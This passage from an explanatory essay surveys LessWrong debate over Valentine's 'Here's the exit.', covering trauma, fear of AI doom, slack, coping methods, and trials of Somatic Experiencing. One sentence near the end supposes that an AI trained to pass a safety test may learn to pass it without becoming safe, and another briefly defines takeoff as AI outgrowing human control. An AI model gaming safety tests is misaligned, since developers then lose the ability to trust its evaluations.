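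Valentine was more careful in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He suggested that people who describe the world as doomed might be expressing pain from before they had words. He acknowledged that this idea might be hard to disprove conclusively, and wrote that people who were quite sure of their view of AI could sensibly ignore it as a "hard-to-falsify distraction". He proposed that if things still felt basically the same in 2028, the community should pause and reconsider its focus on doom. Several readers found this much more reasonable than "Here's the exit."

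Others still objected to what one of them called Bulverism, which means explaining why people hold a belief instead of showing that it's false. One replied that building a superintelligence without reliable ways to shape its behavior is dangerous no matter how much the leading AI researchers were held as babies. Another considered themselves grimmer and more traumatized than most people on LessWrong, yet expected advanced AI to arrive much later than most of them did. That is only one case, but it goes against the idea that more pain produces more urgent forecasts.

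The 2028 check doesn't solve the problem either. In 2025 a commenter pointed out that most people they knew with fairly short forecasts expected the critical period around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be little evidence against those forecasts. It would be stronger evidence against the shortest forecasts. But a missed date wouldn't show that trauma had misled the forecasters, because they could have misjudged computing power, research progress or politics.

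### The style, and a reader it frightened

The most detailed criticism of the post's style appears in *All of Duncan Sabien (Deactivated)'s Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's collection of his comments. Sabien thought that many people on the forum needed Valentine's core message, and that getting it across might even take some kind of shock. But he said readers had to accept it along with "manipulative narrativemancy", his term for using a story to steer them.

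Sabien went through the post line by line. In his reading, Valentine made himself look brave and his message important by announcing that he was about to do something rude, and placed himself above the argument as its judge by praising Yudkowsky's skill. Sabien took the "yet" in "too opaque for you just yet" to imply that a reader who kept listening would come to agree. He compared Valentine to a colorblind person who doesn't realize there are colors he can't see. He thought the post had opened some people's eyes while lowering the quality of thinking on the site, though he allowed that he could be wrong.

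Some of this is uncharitable, since a writer can praise someone's skill because he admires it. The complaint about "just yet" is stronger, because the phrase leaves no room for a reader who understands and disagrees. Valentine eventually replied that he had been reflecting on the criticism and taking in what truth he could find in it, but that he strongly disagreed with Sabien's account of what he had been trying to do. He could have been sincere and still put pressure on his readers.

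Another critic told Valentine that he was trying to disarm people's objections so they would accept his frame. He answered that he refused to help "pave the world in leather" when people could learn to wear shoes. That may be good advice for a confident reader, but he had written for people who were frightened and close to breaking down, and they were the least likely to be able to protect themselves. The same critic suggested that he state at the top whom the post was for, and he agreed that this might have helped other readers relax.

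Perhaps the most awkward response came from a reader who already lived much as Valentine recommends. They limited their work on extinction risks to a healthy amount, kept clients outside the field to stay grounded, and were interested in trauma and the body. The post made them feel "awful, highly activated, and helpless". They skimmed it only so they could comment fairly, then followed one of their own rules, to stop when something felt bad without waiting for a justification. They thought that people escape a spiral of fear by learning to trust themselves, and that the post was scaring them into distrusting themselves again.

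Valentine had anticipated some of this. After telling readers that their own minds might "literally kill" them, he wrote that he hesitated to say it because he imagined it "creating even more body alarm". He said it anyway because he thought it was true, and Yudkowsky could have defended "Death With Dignity" the same way.

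## Must people overcome the fear before they can work on AI risk?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found much of "Here's the exit" useful. He agreed that people often make bad decisions out of deep fear, and paying attention to his body had helped him get over his annoyance at the post. But he disliked the post's choice between getting sober and staying drunk. He expected that almost all the good and important work in history came from people who were still coming to terms with their emotions, rather than people who had dealt with their traumas before starting.

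Nobody has done the count, but examples are easy to find. Charles Darwin was often ill and anxious in the two decades before he published *On the Origin of Species*. Such cases show that people can do excellent work before they find peace, but not that fear is harmless, which Ngo never claimed. He thought his point held best for concrete research and less well for high-level strategy, which he felt rationalists spent far too much time on. That distinction makes sense, because a researcher who runs an experiment may learn within days that she was wrong, while a strategist can go years without finding out.

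### When healing becomes the distraction

Ngo worried that "process your trauma first" could itself spread as a harmful meme, because it puts one task before all others. Even so, he thought most rationalists would do well to move in that direction. Another commenter warned that people can go in circles trying to heal at least as easily as they can working on AI risk, and had seen this happen to themselves and several friends. Someone who thinks "I'm traumatized and need to fix it before I can do anything" can end up just as stuck as someone who thinks they have to save the future first.

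A member of the LessWrong team described the same trap in *My "2.9 trauma limit"*. Some of the writer's acquaintances who got deeply into processing trauma seemed to get stuck there for good, as if addicted to small epiphanies. When the writer's own troubles piled up after the pandemic, they decided to keep a day job while working through them. They expected this to take about three months, but it took closer to a year and a half. If they had insisted on healing first, they would have been away from work all that time.

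One reader of that post took time off and found an introspective technique that seemed to work wonderfully, but most of the gains vanished when they went back to work. They concluded that people can use endless processing to avoid their hardest problems, and should keep checking whether they are getting better at the things they care about. Healing of this kind is an addiction by Valentine's definition, since it brings relief without addressing the cause. The reader's experience is also a good reason to keep working, because a job is one place where people find out whether their calm will last.

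### How much Valentine conceded

Valentine granted that people can get lost in "navel-gazing", but he called Ngo's summary a straw man. He was asking people to deal only with the one pattern that drives the game. Until they had dissolved it or could keep it from steering them, he saw "basically no point" in their working on AI risk. He thought most people would find dissolving it easier. Ngo revised his objection and said he disagreed with the narrower version too.

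The clarification reduces how much people have to heal, but they still have to heal before working on AI risk. It is also a smaller concession than it seems, because when Ngo asked how recognizing the illusion was related to healing trauma, Valentine replied that for practical purposes they were the same thing. So a frightened reader who is told she only has to see through the game still has to bring the old pain into awareness. She will also have trouble knowing when she has finished, because Valentine says people in the game can't tell from the inside whether they are solving a problem or distracting themselves.

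Valentine sees no point in the work until people face the pain, because he thinks everything they do before then will be "at least partly in service to distraction". But work can be partly a distraction and still succeed. A surgeon who takes extra shifts to avoid an unhappy home may still remove the tumor, and her colleagues can check the result even if she misjudges her motives. Valentine made a similar point about forecasters in the comments on an earlier post, where he said that people who make clear predictions are mostly safe from muddled thinking, just as a basketball player can always see whether the ball went in. By that standard, a frightened researcher's proof or experiment may be sound. Her fear is more likely to do harm when she is choosing what to work on or deciding whether a desperate plan is justified.

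People can also control the pattern in other ways. The commenter who had used AI strategy as an escape did so mostly by becoming more secure socially, so that less depended on being the sort of person who worries about AI, and by setting themselves strict rules in advance. This comes close to Valentine's second option, but it involved little of the inward attention he recommends.

### Why he wanted people to strive less

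Valentine's larger reason for putting the inner work first was that he thought frightened striving helped cause the danger. He had set out part of this view on March 8, 2022, in "We're already in AI takeoff". An AI takeoff usually means a period when AI systems rapidly outgrow human control. Valentine argued that something like it was already under way, running on human minds.

Valentine starts with ideologies, political movements and companies, which he calls "egregores" or "hypercreatures" and treats as living things that compete for people's minds and money. He thinks they can pursue goals that hardly anyone involved would choose. For example, Americans still struggle with their tax returns although the technology exists to make filing easy, and he says that the head of a tax software company would lose the job if they stopped serving the interest that keeps filing hard.

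He then argues that these groups most easily capture people who are numb and out of touch with the physical world, which is also why so few can look at AI risk without going "nuts or numb". He thinks aligning AI is too big for any individual, so those who try to do it out of desperation end up serving whatever group has captured them, and may build that group's goals into the AI. He concludes that individuals should clear their own minds, and that this has to come before AI alignment.

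Valentine said in the comments that what matters is whether today's hypercreatures create AI, and that it hardly matters whether AI ends up serving them. The same argument can be made without treating ideas as alive. Companies may race to build dangerous AI because their rivals are racing, even if many of their employees would rather stop. That is a serious worry. Clearing one's mind is one possible response, but governments could also change the incentives by law.

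Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was unconvinced. He listed people who had contributed most to work on alignment, including Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano, and said they had mostly focused on concrete questions. As far as he knew, none had made a project of fighting egregores. His list also included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed eight months later, which shows how hard it is to pick such people. Someone replied that the big contributors tend to be free of the influences Valentine was describing. Perhaps they are, but if they became free without making it a project, others may be able to as well.

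Another commenter said that movements to free people from society's bad ideas before doing anything else have never succeeded, and have almost always left their members with worse ideas. That is too sweeping, but the commenter made a better point about the first scientists, who developed better ways of thinking by trying to find out how objects fall and how animals evolved. Valentine himself had given the birth of science as an early example of a friendly hypercreature. If the commenter is right, people created his best example by working on specific problems.

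A third commenter objected that alignment includes hard technical problems that may take a long time to solve. A saner society would be more likely to give researchers that time, but they would still have to do the research.

### Coffee, arms races and slack

In the comments on "Here's the exit.", Valentine wrote that it would be worth letting some potential Olympic athletes fall short if everyone had more "psychic breathing room". He called this the main hope for dealing with the real problem. Ben Pace thought this was Valentine's most surprising claim and asked him to argue for it, saying his own agreement swung between 20 and 80 percent. Valentine spent a month on an answer, scrapped it, and on December 31 posted what he called a worse version, *Slack matters more than any outcome*. Slack is room to act or rest that pressure and obligation haven't taken up.

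His main example is coffee. If his house were on fire, he wouldn't be too tired to deal with it, so he reasons that the energy must be there. When he drinks coffee to get through some writing, he overrides whatever in his body is keeping his energy lower. His brain adapts by growing more receptors for adenosine, the chemical whose effect caffeine blocks. Eventually he needs coffee just to feel normal, and he may not have the slack to get through withdrawal if he wants to stop.

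Valentine generalizes from this that when people use force against something that can adapt, it pushes back. The struggle uses up slack on both sides, and they never learn why it was resisting. He sees the same pattern in couples where one partner pursues and the other withdraws, and in political fights where each side's efforts make the other more entrenched. He calls the result "adaptive entropy" and concludes that nobody can solve AI risk by trying to solve it directly. In his view, people who stopped trying would have more room to listen, change their minds and cooperate, and would stop passing the pressure on to others. He thinks each of them would benefit by their own standards, so nobody would have to sacrifice anything for the group.

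Pace got the argument he had asked for, but little evidence. The post explains how striving could be self-defeating, with examples that many readers will recognize. It doesn't show that this happens often enough to outweigh what striving achieves, or that calmer individuals would together make the world safer. An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to a rival that doesn't, even if its researchers are calm. Valentine also makes a large exception for someone who has a brilliant insight and builds a friendly AI, which he writes "overrides basically everything". Many people who work on alignment hope for such an insight, or for a series of smaller ones.

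One reader took notes on the post sentence by sentence and thought its attitude was underrated on LessWrong, but found the rejection of force overstated. When a state defeats every private army, it wins by force, and people can then put down their weapons and relax. Competition between companies wastes a lot of effort but also pushes them to do better work. And some tasks, like digging a ditch, don't involve an opponent.

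AI research includes both kinds of task. A mathematical problem doesn't get harder because someone badly wants to solve it. But if developers train an AI system to pass a safety test, it may learn to pass the test without becoming safe, and training it harder could make the problem worse. Valentine's warning applies well to that case, though the developers could heed it by designing a better test, whatever their state of mind.

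### Two ways to work while afraid

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky described how he copes with expecting the end of the world. First, he considers going mad at the end of the world a cliché, and as an author he declines to write himself that way. Second, he remembers that the end of the world isn't about him. As a teenager he had tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI, and he later reviewed his mistakes but didn't make his regret the center of the story. Third, he just decides to stay sane. He thinks people do some crazy things mainly because they expect to, so he avoids telling himself that he will fall apart at the next piece of bad news.

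Yudkowsky doubts that many readers can copy him, and tells them to find their own methods. When he calls sanity "a skill issue", he means that people can hope to learn it, and he doesn't blame those who haven't. He accepts that some people have a problem with brain chemistry that medication would fix faster than thinking would. But he doesn't trace distress about AI to earlier pain, and he would probably see a long search for it as another way of making the end of the world about oneself. He also doesn't ask people to become calm before they work. He says he has no simple way to switch off suffering, and asks only that people not act stupidly because of it.

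Raymond Arnold, who had asked Valentine to write the post, said that similar advice had helped him be less melodramatic. But Kaj Sotala said that people whose sense of meaning depends on the world outlasting them may no longer know what a sane response would be. Another commenter added that people can also protect their stability by dismissing whatever threatens it, which is less dramatic than panic but can leave them just as wrong. Valentine would object too, since deciding to be sane looks a lot like the inner force he warns against.

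*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby, 2025) gives advice much closer to Valentine's. Ruby, who writes on LessWrong under that name, had recently become a father and did not know whether his daughter would live to be a teenager. He compares his feelings to those of someone whose loved one is terminally ill, except that everyone has the illness. He tells readers to believe the truth even when it hurts, keep looking at it, and make room for the feelings that follow, then get whatever value they can, both by enjoying life now and by working for a better future. His approach draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to allow painful feelings while acting on their values.

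Ruby and Valentine both tell people to stop avoiding the feeling, but they disagree about what it is. Ruby considers it an appropriate response to a terrible situation. He doesn't look for an older pain behind it, though he suspects that people who can think of nothing but doom also have a mental health problem, for which he recommends treatment. He also doesn't think people must be calm before they work, because they can feel several things at once. But he warns that desperation makes people less effective and depression makes their predictions gloomier, so he tries to leave a gap between feeling something and acting on it.

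In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), Ruby reviewed "Here's the exit." He liked its practical advice but wasn't sure that bad feelings are "a strict blocker of productivity". His own practice suggests a more modest rule, that people should avoid making important decisions in a panic. Valentine's second option, keeping the pattern from steering, could mean little more than this. Most of Valentine's critics could accept that version, but it wouldn't support his claim that work done before people manage this is basically pointless.

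### Does the remedy work?

Peter Levine's Somatic Experiencing is close to what Valentine recommends, and researchers have tested it mainly on people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or some of its symptoms. Brom, Stokar and colleagues ran what they believed was the first randomized trial of the method, reported in *Somatic Experiencing for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2017). They assigned 33 people with PTSD to 15 weekly sessions and 30 to a waiting list, and found a statistically significant benefit. But people on a waiting list get no regular attention from a therapist and have less reason to expect improvement, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from the method.

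*Somatic Experiencing for patients with low back pain* (Andersen, Ellegaard and colleagues, 2020) used a tougher comparison. Its patients had both back pain and post-traumatic symptoms. One group received 12 sessions of Somatic Experiencing along with physiotherapy, and the other received physiotherapy alone. The groups did not differ significantly on any outcome at any point. Disability fell by 20 percent in both, and post-traumatic symptoms fell a little, so the therapy would have looked effective without the physiotherapy-only group.

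The wider evidence on body-based treatments is mixed but fairly encouraging. *Body-based therapies and transcranial magnetic stimulation for posttraumatic stress disorder* (2026) reports that reviews pooling many trials show small to moderate improvements in PTSD, though results vary a good deal, and that yoga has the best support. In one trial of 64 women with treatment-resistant PTSD, 52 percent of those who did yoga no longer met the criteria for PTSD after ten weeks, compared with 21 percent of those who took health classes.

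These studies make it plausible that attending to the body helps some frightened people feel better, but none of them tests Valentine's claim about work. The participants were not seeking help for fear of AI, and the researchers measured their health, so the results can't show whether calmer people do better research on AI risk or whether frightened people make the danger worse.

A commenter on "Here's the exit." proposed a more direct test. Two groups would work on the same research problem, one in "doom mode" and one in "sober mode", to see which made more progress. If people chose their own group, the sober group might do better because its members had more experience or safer jobs. A fairer version would recruit researchers who were already alarmed, teach a random half of them Valentine's exercise, and have judges rate everyone's work without knowing who had learned it. A third group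 could take up running, to help show whether any benefit came from Valentine's method or just from calming down.

Such a trial could show within months whether the exercise helps alarmed people solve a problem that someone else has chosen. It would be a much weaker test of Valentine's more serious charge, that frightened people choose the wrong problems and make things worse. To test that, the judges would have to follow the researchers for years and agree on which projects had done harm, and people who work on AI risk already disagree about which projects are harmful.
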